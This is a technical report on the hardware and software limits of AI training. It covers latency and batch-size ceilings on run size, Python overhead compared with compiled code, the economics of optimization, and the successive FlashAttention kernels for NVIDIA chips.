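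Reaching the latency limit at the same pace is much less likely because of the cost. At the 2024 rental price of $3.50 an hour for an H100, a run of 10³⁰ FLOP would cost more than a trillion dollars. In a study that also considered power, chip production and data, Epoch AI concluded that runs of 2 × 10²⁹ FLOP would probably be feasible by 2030. That is ten times the utilization threshold for H100s but only a hundredth of the latency limit.

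### Faster links, larger batches and sparse models

The threshold of 2 × 10²⁸ FLOP applies to H100s in servers of eight, with a slower network between servers. Erdil and Schneider-Joseph also simulated better hardware, for both ordinary (dense) models and sparse ones, their term for mixture-of-experts models:

| H100 cluster | Dense models, FLOP | Sparse models, FLOP |
|---|---|---|
| Standard | 2 × 10²⁸ | 7 × 10²⁸ |
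| All delays ten times shorter | 1 × 10²⁹ | 7 × 10²⁸ |
| All GPUs connected by the fast links | 4 × 10²⁹ | 7 × 10²⁹ |
| Both improvements | 5 × 10³¹ | 1 × 10³² |

Hardware makers have improved bandwidth more than latency. NVIDIA now connects 72 GPUs with fast links, up from eight, so developers can cut matrices into more pieces without using the slower network. This moves real clusters some way toward the third row. However, a Rubin GPU also does four times as much 16-bit arithmetic as an H100, so it needs faster links to keep the same balance between computation and communication. Epoch AI found that latency had improved more slowly since 2017 than any other relevant measure of hardware performance.

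Larger batches could matter more, and they don't require new chips. When Epoch AI put Zhang and colleagues' batch-size law into the simulation, the utilization threshold rose from 2 × 10²⁸ to 3 × 10³⁰ FLOP. With DeepSeek's law, it rose to 3 × 10³³.

Both laws describe training with Adam-type methods, which adjust each weight separately. *SOAP, Muon, and Beyond* (Khona, Vavre and colleagues, 2026) tested two methods that treat each weight matrix as a whole. With batches of up to 100 million tokens, both methods kept training stable and used data efficiently, while results with AdamW, the standard version of Adam, got worse. The original simulation assumed batches of about 27 million tokens at the threshold. By the square rule, increasing that to 100 million would raise the threshold about 14-fold, to almost 3 × 10²⁹ FLOP.

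The largest model in these tests had 72 billion weights, but a dense model at the threshold would have about 13 trillion, so the result may not hold at that size. The new methods also need whole matrices, which makes the work harder to divide, so Khona and colleagues had to write a system that assigns complete layers to different GPUs.

Their largest model was a mixture of experts, which makes large batches easier to use. If each token goes to 8 of 256 experts, each expert receives about 3% of the batch. The experts, which usually hold over 90% of the weights, can therefore stay below their critical batch size even when the batch is very large. The layers that all tokens share don't get this benefit because they process the full batch.

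Sparsity also has a disadvantage, because each expert's matrix multiplications involve fewer tokens and so do less arithmetic per byte. In Erdil and Schneider-Joseph's formula, sparsity raises the limit only if the usable batch grows faster than the square root of the number of experts. They had little evidence on whether it grows that fast.

### Several sites and reinforcement learning

Training across several sites lets a company use more chips than a single location can power. Google trained Gemini 2.5 in more than one data center. Data parallelism is the best method for training across sites, since each site can hold its own copy of the model and the copies exchange gradients only once per step. If two sites each train a copy of a model with a trillion weights, each has to send the other about 2 TB of 16-bit gradients per step. If a step takes ten seconds, the link between them has to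 carry 1.6 trillion bits a second in each direction.

Distance adds little delay when a training step takes ten seconds, because a signal travels 1,000 kilometers through optical fiber in about 5 milliseconds. But at the latency limit, an entire step lasts 4 milliseconds, so distant sites could not exchange gradients in time. Splitting a run between sites therefore eases the power shortage but does not raise the latency limit.

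Sites can also exchange results less often. In DiLoCo, a method Google DeepMind researchers published in 2023, each site takes hundreds of steps on its own before the sites combine their changes. It matched ordinary training in tests on small language models. Erdil and Schneider-Joseph's limit does not cover such methods, because it assumes all chips work from the same weights at every step. If these methods worked equally well on the largest models, the limit would apply to each site separately rather than to the whole run.

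Developers have also moved more of their compute to reinforcement learning. At the launch of Grok 4, xAI showed a chart in which reinforcement learning used roughly as much compute as the earlier training on text. Much of this work is generating answers, and GPUs working on different answers don't need to exchange gradients. They only need a copy of the new weights after each round, so a company can spread these GPUs over many sites.

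But the rounds have to run in order, and each takes much longer than an ordinary training step. At 4.7 minutes a round, the time for a 32,000-token answer in the earlier example, about 28,000 rounds fit in three months. Adding more answers to each round helps only up to the task's critical batch size. McCandlish and colleagues expected that size to be larger for complex reinforcement learning tasks than for other kinds of training, because it is hard to tell which actions led to a good result, and this makes the gradient noisier.

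## Matrix multiplication in Python and in C: the cost of high-level languages

Training steps run one after another, so any time that software wastes within a step makes the whole run longer. Researchers write most of that software in Python, a slow, high-level language. A single line of Python can stand for many machine instructions, which the programmer doesn't choose. C is lower-level, and its programmers decide how to arrange data in memory and in what order to read it.

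In *There's plenty of room at the Top*, Leiserson, Thompson and colleagues (2020) multiplied two 4,096-by-4,096 matrices in plain Python, then improved the program until it ran about 63,000 times as fast. A chart from the paper, reproduced by Hennessey (2020), splits this speedup into four factors: about 50 for moving to C, 7 for using all 18 processor cores, 20 for better use of the caches, and 9 for vector instructions, which work on several numbers at once.

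*Introduction & Matrix Multiplication*, an MIT lecture (Leiserson, 2018), describes an earlier version of the experiment in more, smaller steps. All the figures in this table come from the lecture, and its timings differ from the paper's. The machine had a peak of 836 billion FLOP/s, so this multiplication's 137 billion FLOP would ideally take 0.16 seconds.

| Version | Seconds | Gain on previous version | Gain on Python | Share of peak |
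|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nested loops in Python | 21,042 | – | 1 | 0.0008% |
| Java | 2,387 | 8.8 | 9 | 0.007% |
| C | 1,156 | 2.1 | 18 | 0.014% |
| Loops in a better order | 178 | 6.5 | 118 | 0.09% |
| Compiler optimization switched on | 54.6 | 3.3 | 385 | 0.3% |
| All 18 cores | 3.04 | 18 | 6,921 | 5.4% |
| Tiles | 1.79 | 1.7 | 11,772 | 9.2% |
| Repeated division into quarters | 1.30 | 1.4 | 16,197 | 12.6% |
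| Vector instructions chosen by the compiler | 0.70 | 1.9 | 30,272 | 23.5% |
| Vector instructions written by hand | 0.39 | 1.8 | 53,292 | 41.7% |
| Intel's own library | 0.41 | 0.97 | 51,497 | 40.1% |

### From six hours to 0.4 seconds

The Python version spends its time on one statement, `C[i][j] += A[i][k] * B[k][j]`, which it executes 69 billion times. A program called the interpreter carries out each statement as it comes up. According to Algorithmica's *Programming Languages*, the interpreter looks up what each name refers to, finds that it is a list, looks up how lists handle square brackets, and fetches the row before it can start on the column. On the lecture's 2.9 GHz processor, each multiplication and addition takes about 890 clock ticks this way, though one core can do eight such pairs in a single tick.

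C avoids this work because a compiler translates the whole program into machine instructions before it runs. Java lies in between. A Java program starts out interpreted, and while it runs, a just-in-time (JIT) compiler translates the parts that run most often.

Switching from Python to C made the program 18 times faster, and improving the C version made it nearly 3,000 times faster again. The order of the loops affects speed because the processor fetches memory in blocks of eight numbers. The first C program read down the columns of the second matrix, where consecutive numbers are 4,096 places apart in memory, so it used only one number from each block. With the two inner loops swapped, the program does the same arithmetic but reads along the rows and uses all eight. The worst of the six possible loop orders took 3,057 seconds, 17 times as long as the best.

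Using more cores can also slow a program down if the work is divided badly. Splitting the outermost loop among 18 cores made the program 18 times faster. When Leiserson split the innermost loop instead, the program took 532 seconds, almost ten times as long as on a single core, because it had to coordinate the cores nearly 17 million times.

Tiles let the program reuse numbers that are already in the cache. Computing one row of the product, which has 4,096 numbers, takes 16.8 million reads and writes. Computing a 64 × 64 tile, which has just as many numbers, takes only 528,000. Repeatedly dividing the matrices into quarters produces pieces that fit every level of cache. The first version that did this took 94 seconds because it divided the matrices down to single numbers and spent most of its time on function calls. Stopping at blocks of 32 × 32 reduced the time to 1.3 seconds.

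Few programs have this much room for improvement. PyPy's *Repeating a Matrix Multiplication Benchmark* (2018) warns that Python is so unsuited to this task that the results are exaggerated. Leiserson told his students not to expect gains of this size elsewhere.

### Fast code called from Python

Python programmers normally multiply matrices with a library such as NumPy, whose main routines are compiled code. In a quick test in *True Stories of Algorithmic Improvement*, NumPy multiplied two 1,000 × 1,000 matrices in about 40 milliseconds, while nested Python loops took over two minutes.

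Python can even beat C or C++ this way. *A graphical user interface software for lattice QCD based on Python acceleration* (2024) reports that a Python program multiplied two 2,000 × 2,000 matrices in 0.117 seconds using NumPy and Numba, a JIT compiler for Python. A plain triple loop in C++ took 82 seconds, 700 times as long. In *Optimizing matrix multiplication*, michalpitr found that the 4,096 × 4,096 product took 480 seconds in C even with compiler optimizations on, against 2.6 seconds with a tuned library. Speed therefore depends much more on how well the innermost loops are written than on which language calls them.

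A neural network in PyTorch works the same way, since Python only queues the kernels and the GPU does the arithmetic. As long as Python stays ahead of the GPU, its slowness costs nothing. The time for a step is roughly

max(number of kernels × time to queue one, total time the kernels take on the GPU)

Either Python or the GPU can limit the speed of a model with a billion weights. Suppose Python and PyTorch together take 5 microseconds to queue a kernel. A training step on 16,000 tokens requires about 10¹⁴ FLOP, which takes an H100 at least 97 milliseconds. If the step consists of 1,000 kernels, queueing them all takes only 5 milliseconds, so rewriting that part in C++ would save almost no time.

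When the same model generates text for one user, the GPU needs 0.6 milliseconds per token to read 2 GB of weights. Python needs 1.5 milliseconds to launch the 300 kernels for each token, so the GPU is idle 60% of the time. The user gets at most 670 tokens a second, although the GPU could generate nearly 1,700.

Faster hardware makes this worse. In the earlier example, one B200 took 8.75 milliseconds per token to read the model's 70 billion weights, and Python could queue 800 kernels in less than half that time. Splitting the model across eight GPUs cuts the reading time to 1.1 milliseconds, but Python still takes 4 milliseconds to queue the kernels. This limits each user to 250 tokens a second instead of 914.

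NVIDIA's remedy is CUDA graphs, which record a sequence of kernels once and replay it with a single launch. The sequence has to use the same kernels, array sizes and memory addresses each time. This suits text generation well, but not a program whose next step depends on its latest result. In such a program, Python must also wait for the GPU to finish before it can read the result, and the GPU then sits idle until Python queues more work. If this happens in every layer, the queue no longer hides Python's overhead.

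### Data, simulators and agents

Some parts of an AI program, such as preparing training data, don't run on the GPU, and the Python interpreter can slow them considerably. Ordinary Python has a global lock that lets only one thread at a time run Python code within a process, so PyTorch's data loader starts several processes instead. (Python 3.14, released in October 2025, officially supports a version without the lock.) Suppose a GPU can train on 2,500 images a second and a CPU core can prepare 200. With eight cores per GPU, the GPU gets 1,600 images a second and is idle over a third of the time.

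Developers often speed up Python programs by moving the slow part into a compiled language. The AI company Hugging Face, for example, used Rust to write its library for splitting text into tokens. The practice is common well beyond AI. Rust was used in a quarter to a third of the compiled code that developers uploaded to Python's package index for new projects in 2025, according to Slashdot's *Survey Finds More Python Developers Like PostgreSQL, AI Coding Agents*.

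Simulators are harder to speed up. In reinforcement learning, a robot or game player often practices in a simulated environment, which has to compute the result of one action before the network can choose the next. *HPC with Python* (van Zon, 2026), from a course on supercomputing, reports that a simulation of diffusion took 1,137 seconds in Python and 1.9 seconds in C++. If a simulator accounts for 90% of the training time and moving it to C++ gives the same 600-fold speedup, training as a whole becomes almost ten times faster. By Amdahl's law, a faster simulator could not raise that above ten, because the other 10% of the training time would stay the same.

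In 2021, NVIDIA researchers presented Isaac Gym, which runs the robot simulation on the same GPU as the neural network. They reported that robots learned complex tasks 100 to 1,000 times faster than with simulators that run on CPUs. Much of that gain came from simulating thousands of robots at once and not copying data between chips, so the programming language doesn't explain all of it.

Developers also use Python to coordinate AI agents, programs in which a language model repeatedly chooses an action and receives the result. With a single agent, a few milliseconds of Python hardly matter when the model takes ten seconds to reply. But if 10,000 agents each act once every ten seconds, and each action needs 5 milliseconds of Python, the agents create 50 seconds of work every ten seconds. The developer has to split that work among at least five processes, which is easy if the agents don't depend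 on one another.

In September 2024, the vLLM project measured this overhead in its open-source program for serving language models to many users. When the program ran a model with 8 billion weights on an H100, the GPU was calculating only 38% of the time. Handling web requests took 33% and deciding which requests to process next took 29%. The developers moved the request handling to a separate process and overlapped more of the remaining work with the GPU's calculations. Together with other changes, this raised throughput 2.7-fold for that model and 1.8-fold for one with 70 billion weights, whose longer kernels had hidden more of the overhead. The developers kept the program in Python, so the slowdown was due as much to the program's organization as to its language.

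### What compilers recover

A compiler can remove some of the overhead without requiring programmers to rewrite their code. PyTorch's `torch.compile` intercepts a program just before the interpreter runs it, collects the PyTorch operations into a graph, and generates kernels that each combine several operations. If it reaches Python code it cannot translate, it ends the graph, leaves that code to the interpreter, and starts a new graph afterwards. The program still works, but the compiler can't combine operations on opposite sides of the break.

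Ansel and colleagues tested it in *PyTorch 2* (2024) on more than 180 models with an A100. On average, inference ran 2.27 times as fast and training ran 1.41 times as fast. Most of the improvement came from fusion, which reduces memory traffic, so only part of it came from reducing Python's overhead. The training speedup is well below the two to four times that the host of He's talk mentioned.

Large language models gain less from compilation. Liang and colleagues (2024) trained a Llama model with 8 billion weights on 128 H100s to test TorchTitan, PyTorch's system for large training runs. Compilation increased the speed on each GPU from 5,645 to 6,482 tokens a second, or 15%. Adding 8-bit arithmetic increased it to 9,319, so the number format mattered more than the compiler. Most of the training time for a model of this size goes to large matrix multiplications that NVIDIA's engineers had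 already tuned, so a compiler has little left to improve.

Compiling takes time too. If it takes two minutes and makes training 1.41 times as fast, it saves time overall only when the uncompiled run would have lasted more than seven minutes. A researcher who changes the model after every short test may be better off not compiling. The compiler also generally can't produce a better algorithm for an operation, so researchers who need one write their own kernels, in CUDA or in a somewhat higher-level language such as Triton.

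### How much time Python saves its programmers

Slow languages became popular while processors were getting faster every year. Leiserson compares an Apple II from 1977, which ran at 1 MHz and cost $1,395, with a Power Macintosh from 2004, which ran at 1,800 MHz and cost $1,499. In MIT CSAIL's *If transistors can’t get smaller, then software developers have to get smarter*, he explains that programmers could therefore put ease of writing before speed and rely on new chips to run their code faster. After 2004, clock speeds stopped rising, and manufacturers instead added cores and vector units, which a plain Python loop doesn't use.

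It is harder to measure how much time high-level languages save programmers than how much they slow programs down. Lutz Prechelt's comparison of seven languages (2000) is still among the most useful attempts, because it covers 80 solutions, written by many people, to the same task of turning telephone numbers into words from a dictionary. Programmers who used the scripting languages (Python, Perl, Rexx and Tcl) needed at most about half as much time as those who used C, C++ or Java, and their programs were half as long. Prechelt found no clear difference in reliability. The scripting-language programs typically used about twice as much memory as those in C and C++, and took five to ten times as long to load the dictionary.

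Prechelt recognized that the comparison was not a fair experiment. The C, C++ and Java programmers were mostly students working under observation, while the others were volunteers from the internet who reported their own hours. The volunteers may have been more skilled or may have underreported their hours. Differences between individual programmers were also about as large as those between languages. The task took only hours, so the results are weak evidence about systems that large teams maintain for years.

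Nanz and Furia (2015) compared far more programs: 7,087 solutions to 745 tasks in eight languages, taken from the website Rosetta Code. They also found that languages like Python needed less code and that C was fastest on large inputs. But programs in compiled languages with strict type checks failed less often when run, a disadvantage of Python that Prechelt's small task had not revealed. Rosetta Code doesn't record how long anyone worked, so its data can't be used to check Prechelt's factor of two in programming time. That factor is plausible for small programs, but there is little evidence for it.

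In March 2025, Microsoft announced that it was moving its TypeScript compiler to Go, a language that compiles to machine code, to make it faster. The compiler had been written in TypeScript itself, which adds type checks to JavaScript. The time to check the 1.5 million lines of the VS Code editor fell from 77.8 seconds to 7.5 seconds, and memory use roughly halved. Anders Hejlsberg, who leads the project, attributed about half of the speedup to machine code and the other half to using several cores, which means that each made the compiler a little over three times as fast.

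The tenfold speedup is far smaller than Leiserson's factor of 53,000 because JavaScript already has a good JIT compiler, and checking a program involves irregular memory access that makes little use of vector units. But many programmers run this compiler all day, so the port saves far more time than it took. The team also kept the structure of the old code, which they had refined in a high-level language for over a decade. They chose Go partly because it manages memory automatically, as JavaScript does, which made a close translation possible.

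### When faster code pays for itself

Whether such work is worthwhile in AI depends largely on how much computing time it saves. The saving is

number of GPUs × price per hour × hours × share of the time saved

A thousand GPUs at $2 an hour each cost $1.44 million for 30 days, so cutting the running time by 10% saves $144,000. If an engineer costs $1 million a year, that saving pays for seven and a half weeks of their work.

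| Job | Cost of the GPUs | Value of a 10% saving | Engineering time it pays for |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8 GPUs for a day | $384 | $38 | 5 minutes |
| The same job 1,000 times | $384,000 | $38,400 | 2 weeks |
| 1,000 GPUs for 30 days | $1.44 million | $144,000 | 7.5 weeks |
| 100,000 GPUs for 90 days | $432 million | $43 million | 43 years |

For a one-off experiment on eight GPUs, almost no optimization is worth an engineer's time. Bernstein (2015), in *The death of optimizing compilers*, quotes Donald Knuth's 1974 advice to forget about small efficiencies "about 97% of the time". Knuth added that programmers should not neglect the other 3%. In AI, much of that 3% is in kernels that thousands of people share, so the second row of the table matters more than it may seem. A library function that saves each user $38 can justify months of work if enough people use it.

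The calculation leaves out delay. A 10% saving shortens a 30-day run by three days. If the laboratory waits seven weeks for the faster code before starting the run, it saves money but gets its model later, so it makes sense to optimize the code while other jobs occupy the chips. The faster code may also contain a mistake that spoils the run. Leiserson and colleagues expect gains from better software to be "opportunistic, uneven, and sporadic", with diminishing returns for each program.

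For a researcher who mainly wants an answer soon, the total time to write and run a program matters more than price. Suppose an idea takes five days to program in Python and ten in C++, in line with Prechelt's factor of two. If the C++ version takes 10% less time to run, it gives the first result sooner only if the Python run would take more than 50 days. For most experiments with standard designs, then, Python speeds up research. AI systems that write code could lower that threshold by making the C++ version quicker to write.

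When no library contains the operation that an idea needs, the researcher can either write a slow prototype or learn to write kernels. Research on capsule networks ran into the same barrier. A slow prototype is usually enough to show whether the idea is worth optimizing. But at van Zon's factor of 600, an experiment that takes eight hours in C++ would take 200 days in plain Python, and few researchers would start it.

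## FlashAttention: rewriting one operation for each new chip

Writing a custom kernel makes most sense for a slow operation that many people run, and nearly every language model runs attention. Since 2022, Tri Dao, who co-invented Mamba, and a changing group of colleagues have written four versions of FlashAttention, a kernel for attention. All four compute the same function. The group rewrote the kernel each time because they had learned to use a chip better or because a new chip had arrived.

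### What standard attention writes to memory

A standard PyTorch program computed attention in at least three kernels. The first multiplied the queries by the keys and wrote the table of match scores, S, to slow memory. The second read S, applied softmax, and wrote the table of shares, P. The third read P and multiplied it by the values.

For a text of 8,192 tokens, S and P each have 67 million entries and take up 134 MB in 16-bit format. A layer has several attention heads, which do the same operation in parallel with different weights, and each head needs its own S and P. The queries, keys, values and output of one head, with 128 numbers per token, take up only 2 MB each. On an H100, writing and reading S and P takes 0.16 milliseconds per head, while the matrix multiplications take 0.03 milliseconds, so by the roofline model, memory bandwidth limits the speed of the operation.

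Many researchers had tried to speed up attention by approximating it, which reduces the arithmetic. *FlashAttention* (Dao, Fu and colleagues, 2022) pointed out that many of these methods ran no faster in practice because they ignored memory traffic. The paper's kernel does all the arithmetic of standard attention, and some of it twice, but never writes the intermediate matrices S and P to slow memory.

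### The running softmax

Softmax makes this difficult. A token with score s gets a share equal to e^s divided by the sum of these exponentials over the whole row, so a program seems to need every score before it can compute any share. Programs also subtract the row's largest score from every score before taking exponentials, because e⁸⁹ is too large for a 32-bit floating-point number. The subtraction doesn't change the shares, but having to find the largest score is another reason to wait for the whole row.

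FlashAttention goes through the row in tiles. For each query it keeps the largest score so far (m), the sum of the exponentials (ℓ) and the sum of the values weighted by those exponentials (o). It handles each tile in four steps:

1. Load a tile of keys and values into the fast memory inside a multiprocessor.
2. Compute the scores s_j for this tile, and let m′ be the larger of m and the highest new score.
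3. Update both sums, where v_j is the value that belongs to score s_j:

   ℓ′ = e^(m − m′) · ℓ + Σ e^(s_j − m′)

   o′ = e^(m − m′) · o + Σ e^(s_j − m′) · v_j

4. Discard the scores and go on to the next tile.

The factor e^(m − m′) rescales the old sums, which the kernel computed with a smaller maximum. After the last tile, the output is o/ℓ.

Suppose a query has the scores 1, 2, 4 and 3, the values are 10, 20, 30 and 40, and each tile holds two of them:

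| | m | ℓ | o |
|---|---|---|---|
| After scores 1 and 2 | 2 | e⁻¹ + 1 = 1.368 | 10e⁻¹ + 20 = 23.68 |
| After scores 4 and 3 | 4 | 1.368e⁻² + 1 + e⁻¹ = 1.553 | 23.68e⁻² + 30 + 40e⁻¹ = 47.92 |

The output is 47.92/1.553 = 30.86. Ordinary softmax gives shares of 3.2%, 8.7%, 64.4% and 23.7%, and the average of the values weighted by these shares is also 30.86. Dao and colleagues prove that the method is exact, although on a real chip the last digits can differ because rounding depends on the order of the additions.

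Training also uses S and P in the backward pass. Standard programs save them, but FlashAttention saves only the output and the final m and ℓ of each row, then recomputes S and P tile by tile. Recomputing values instead of storing them, called rematerialization, usually saves memory but takes more time. Here it saves time too, because the chip can recompute a tile faster than it can fetch one from slow memory.

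Dao and colleagues timed the attention operation in a medium-sized GPT-2 model on an A100, with texts of 1,024 tokens. Over the forward and backward passes, FlashAttention did 13% more arithmetic than the standard program but moved 4.4 GB of data instead of 40.3 GB. It took 7.3 milliseconds instead of 41.7.

The extra memory also grows in proportion to the length of the text instead of its square. The blog post *FlashAttention-3* credits the kernel with helping context lengths grow from 2,000–4,000 tokens to 128,000 and even a million.

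FlashAttention needed no new chip and little new mathematics. Milakov and Gimelshein had published the running softmax in 2018, and Dao and colleagues call tiling and recomputation well-established techniques. But compilers could not generate the combination, because the running softmax is a different algorithm from the standard softmax. PyTorch and TensorFlow also gave programmers too little control over memory, so Dao and colleagues wrote the kernel in CUDA.

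### Four versions and three chips

The figures in this table come mainly from *FlashAttention-2* (Dao, 2023), *FlashAttention-3* (Shah, Bikshandi and colleagues, 2024) and *FlashAttention-4* (Zadouri, Hoehnerbach and colleagues, 2026). Utilization is for 16-bit numbers.

| Version | Chip | Kernel released | Utilization | Speedup | Reason for the rewrite |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | A100 (2020) | Mid-2022 | 25–40% | 2–4× over standard attention | Traffic to slow memory |
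| 2 | A100 (2020) | July 2023 | 50–73% | About 2× over version 1 | Idle multiprocessors, too much work outside the tensor cores |
| 3 | H100 (2022) | July 2024 | Up to 75% | 1.5–2× over version 2 (forward pass) | Tensor cores and a copying unit that work in the background |
| 4 | B200 (2024) | Code about mid-2025, paper March 2026 | Up to 71% | Not measured, because version 3 does not run on the B200 | Tensor cores twice as fast, other units no faster |

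Version 2 ran on the same chip as version 1, so its gain came entirely from better programming. Version 1 gave each head of each text to one group of threads. With 16 heads, a single long text could therefore occupy only 16 of the A100's 108 multiprocessors. In version 2, Dao also divided each head's queries among multiprocessors. He also reduced the arithmetic outside matrix multiplication, because the A100 performs it 16 times more slowly than matrix multiplication. For instance, version 2 divides by ℓ once at the end instead of after every tile.

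The H100 did require new programming. Its tensor cores work asynchronously, so a program can start a multiplication and do something else until the result is ready. A separate unit also copies data asynchronously. FlashAttention-2 did not explicitly use either feature and reached only 35% utilization, while good matrix multiplication kernels reached 80 to 90%.

Shah and colleagues assigned some threads to loading data and the rest to calculating. They split the calculating threads into two groups that take turns, with one group computing softmax while the tensor cores multiply matrices for the other. In one test, taking turns raised the speed from 570 trillion FLOP/s to between 620 and 640 trillion.

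Good software for each new chip has taken roughly a year or more to appear. FlashAttention version 1 came out about two years after the A100, and version 2 about three years after it. Version 3 came out about two years after the H100. The first code for version 4 came out roughly one year after the B200, and it had been public for eight months when its developers wrote a post also titled *FlashAttention-4*. These intervals are approximate because customers receive a chip in quantity some months after NVIDIA announces it.

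Owners could still use the chips in the meantime. In a company announcement of Dao's *FlashAttention-2*, Vijay Thakkar of NVIDIA said that version 2 ran on the H100 without code changes, at four times the original performance. But version 2 reached only 35% of the H100's peak, or about 346 trillion FLOP/s. That was 1.5 times its best speed on the A100, while the peak had risen 3.2-fold between the two chips. Version 3 reached 740 trillion FLOP/s on the H100, so for about two years FlashAttention users got less than half the speed the chip could deliver.

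NVIDIA's customers could also use cuDNN, the company's own library for neural networks. Shah and colleagues acknowledge that cuDNN 9 already used the H100's new instructions, though their own kernel was faster on long texts. Customers therefore had fairly good software for the H100 before they had FlashAttention for it.

Old kernels may not run on a new chip. For example, the B200 does not support the matrix instructions that version 3 relies on. *GPU-Tile-Sim* (2026) simulated an adapted version 3 on a B200 and still found version 4 faster. It attributed the difference to larger tiles and to stages of the calculation that depend less on each other. The test was preliminary because no B200 was available for measurements.

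Chips of the same generation can also need different kernels. According to *MpFA* (2026), attention kernels written for Blackwell gaming cards cannot fully use the data-center version of Blackwell, which moves and stores data differently.

### Version 4 and the exponential bottleneck

The tensor cores in each B200 multiprocessor are twice as fast as those in the H100 at the same clock speed. Two other units that attention depends on did not improve:

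| Per multiprocessor and clock tick | H100 | B200 |
|---|---|---|
| Tensor cores, 16-bit FLOP | 4,096 | 8,192 |
| Exponentials | 16 | 16 |
| Bytes read from shared memory | 128 | 128 |

With 128 numbers per key and value, each attention score needs one exponential and 512 FLOP of matrix multiplication. The exponential takes half as long as the multiplication on the H100, but just as long on the B200. A kernel that did them one after the other would leave the B200's tensor cores idle half the time, even if nothing else slowed it down.

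Zadouri and colleagues calculated the time for a tile of 256 queries and 128 keys. In the forward pass, the multiplications and the exponentials take 2,048 clock ticks each, and reading shared memory takes 1,536. In the backward pass, for a tile of 128 queries, the multiplications take 2,560 ticks and shared memory takes 3,328, or 30% longer. (Their introduction says the other units exceed the multiplications by 25 to 60%, but their detailed figures don't support such an excess in the forward pass.)

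FlashAttention-4 redesigned the pipeline for the B200. Each multiprocessor works on two tiles of 128 queries, and the tensor cores multiply matrices for one tile while a group of threads computes softmax for the other. A third group of threads does the rescaling, so the first two don't have to wait for it. On the H100, the intermediate results took up the threads' registers. The B200 holds them in a separate 256 KB memory on each multiprocessor, which leaves room for larger tiles.

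Next, they computed some of the exponentials in software on the chip's ordinary arithmetic units. The kernel converts each exponential to a power of two and splits the exponent into a whole number and a fraction f. Multiplying by a whole power of two only requires adding to the exponent bits of the number. For the fraction, a polynomial is accurate enough:

2^f ≈ 1 + 0.6951f + 0.2276f² + 0.0771f³

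To compute 2^3.5, for example, the kernel evaluates the polynomial at 0.5, which gives 1.41409, and multiplies by 8 to get 11.3127. The true value is 11.3137. The polynomial's largest error is about 0.009%, while rounding to 16 bits can cause an error of 0.39%, so the approximation hardly affects the result. Zadouri and colleagues compute only 10 to 25% of the exponentials this way, because the method needs extra registers. Computing a quarter of them with the polynomial would reduce the exponential unit's time from 2,048 ticks to 1,536.

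Version 4 also skips most of the rescaling. It updates m only if the maximum has risen enough to make the old sums more than 256 times too large. In the four-number example, the rise from 2 to 4 makes them only 7.4 times too large, so the kernel would keep m = 2. The final sums would be 11.48 and 354.1, and their ratio would still be 30.86.

In the backward pass, shared memory was the main problem. The B200 lets two multiprocessors cooperate on one multiplication, so each loads only half of the second matrix. This cuts the shared-memory time to 2,688 ticks, 5% more than the multiplications take.

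Some of the improvement came from a scheduling change that is not specific to Blackwell. When each token attends only to itself and earlier tokens, as in most language models, the last queries in a text have the most keys to process. Starting with the longest tiles keeps one multiprocessor from working alone at the end. On an H200, this sped up ordinary multi-head attention by 4 to 8%.

Version 4 reached up to 1,613 trillion FLOP/s, which is 71% of the B200's peak if that peak is 2,250 trillion, as Zadouri and colleagues assume, or 65% if it is 2,500 trillion, Dally's figure. In the forward pass, version 4 was 1.1 to 1.3 times as fast as version 9.13 of cuDNN. NVIDIA has since adopted many of the same techniques, and the latest cuDNN performs about equally well.

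NVIDIA also changed the hardware. The B300 computes 32 exponentials per clock cycle, which halves the time they take and makes computing them in software less useful. But four-bit formats make the tensor cores much faster without speeding up softmax, so softmax becomes the bottleneck again (Hu, 2026, *Hardware-Aware FP4 FlashAttention-4*). Low-precision training also requires two copies of each matrix under the usual way of sharing scaling factors, because each matrix is used in two multiplications along different dimensions (*FLAMIA*, 2026).

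### C++, Triton and Python

FlashAttention versions 1 to 3 are written in CUDA C++, which gives programmers control over threads, registers and on-chip memory. In Triton, a higher-level language that Tillet, Kung and Cox introduced in 2019, programmers write Python-like code that loads, multiplies and stores whole tiles, and the compiler decides which thread handles which number. This makes kernels shorter and easier to write, but gives programmers less control when a new chip needs an unusual arrangement.

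Zadouri and colleagues wrote FlashAttention-4 in CuTe-DSL, NVIDIA's kernel language embedded in Python. It provides the same low-level control as NVIDIA's C++ templates, and programmers can insert PTX instructions where it lacks a feature. A compiler turns the code into machine instructions, so the Python syntax doesn't slow the GPU's arithmetic.

The main saving is in programming time. Compile time fell from 55 seconds in version 3 to 2.5 seconds in version 4 for the forward kernel, and from 45 seconds to 1.4 for the backward kernel. A programmer who tests 50 changes to the forward kernel in a day would spend 46 minutes waiting for the old compiler and two minutes for the new one. Zadouri and colleagues say that people with only a few months of GPU experience can now write useful extensions.

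In the FlashAttention-4 paper's tests, its kernel ran the forward pass 2.1 to 2.7 times as fast as a Triton kernel that already used instructions specific to the B200. The two kernels also differ in their algorithms and in how much work experts put into them, so Triton being a high-level language may not explain the whole gap.

A draft from September 2026 makes the language look less important. In *Efficient FlashAttention on Blackwell via Fixed-Shift Softmax and Persistent Scheduling*, Stashuk, Yu and Shah (2026) started from version 4's pipeline and wrote their kernel in TLX, an extension of Triton. (Shah also worked on versions 3 and 4.) TLX gives up some of Triton's simplicity to let programmers assign registers, on-chip memory and background tasks themselves.

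Across 24 test cases on a B200, their kernel was 7.3% faster than version 4 on average:

| | Forward pass | Backward pass |
|---|---|---|
| Every token attends to all tokens | +13.0% | +10.4% |
| Tokens attend only to themselves and earlier ones (causal) | −1.5% | +8.0% |

Language models normally use causal attention, for which the average gain over the forward and backward passes was only 3.1%. The largest gains came from a simpler softmax for non-causal attention. The kernel subtracts a constant chosen in advance instead of tracking the maximum score, so it never has to rescale. This works only within a certain range of scores, outside which the kernel can produce invalid numbers.

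The faster kernel is also less precise. Its worst-case relative error in the query gradients was 1.5%, compared with 0.24% for version 4. Stashuk and colleagues tested it on random inputs, did not train a model with it, and have not released the code. Differences in how the two programs launch their kernels also affected the timings.

They say the result doesn't show that Triton or TLX are better languages, and they plan to add their ideas to version 4. Their kernel does show that a Triton-based language can match the best existing code if it exposes the chip's low-level features. Programmers still need to understand those features.

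### From faster attention to faster training

Attention is only part of a model's computation, so whole training runs speed up less than attention does. In Dao and colleagues' tests of version 1, attention in GPT-2 ran up to 7.6 times as fast as in PyTorch, but training the whole model was up to three times as fast as with a common implementation. Training BERT on texts of 512 tokens was 15% faster than the previous speed record.

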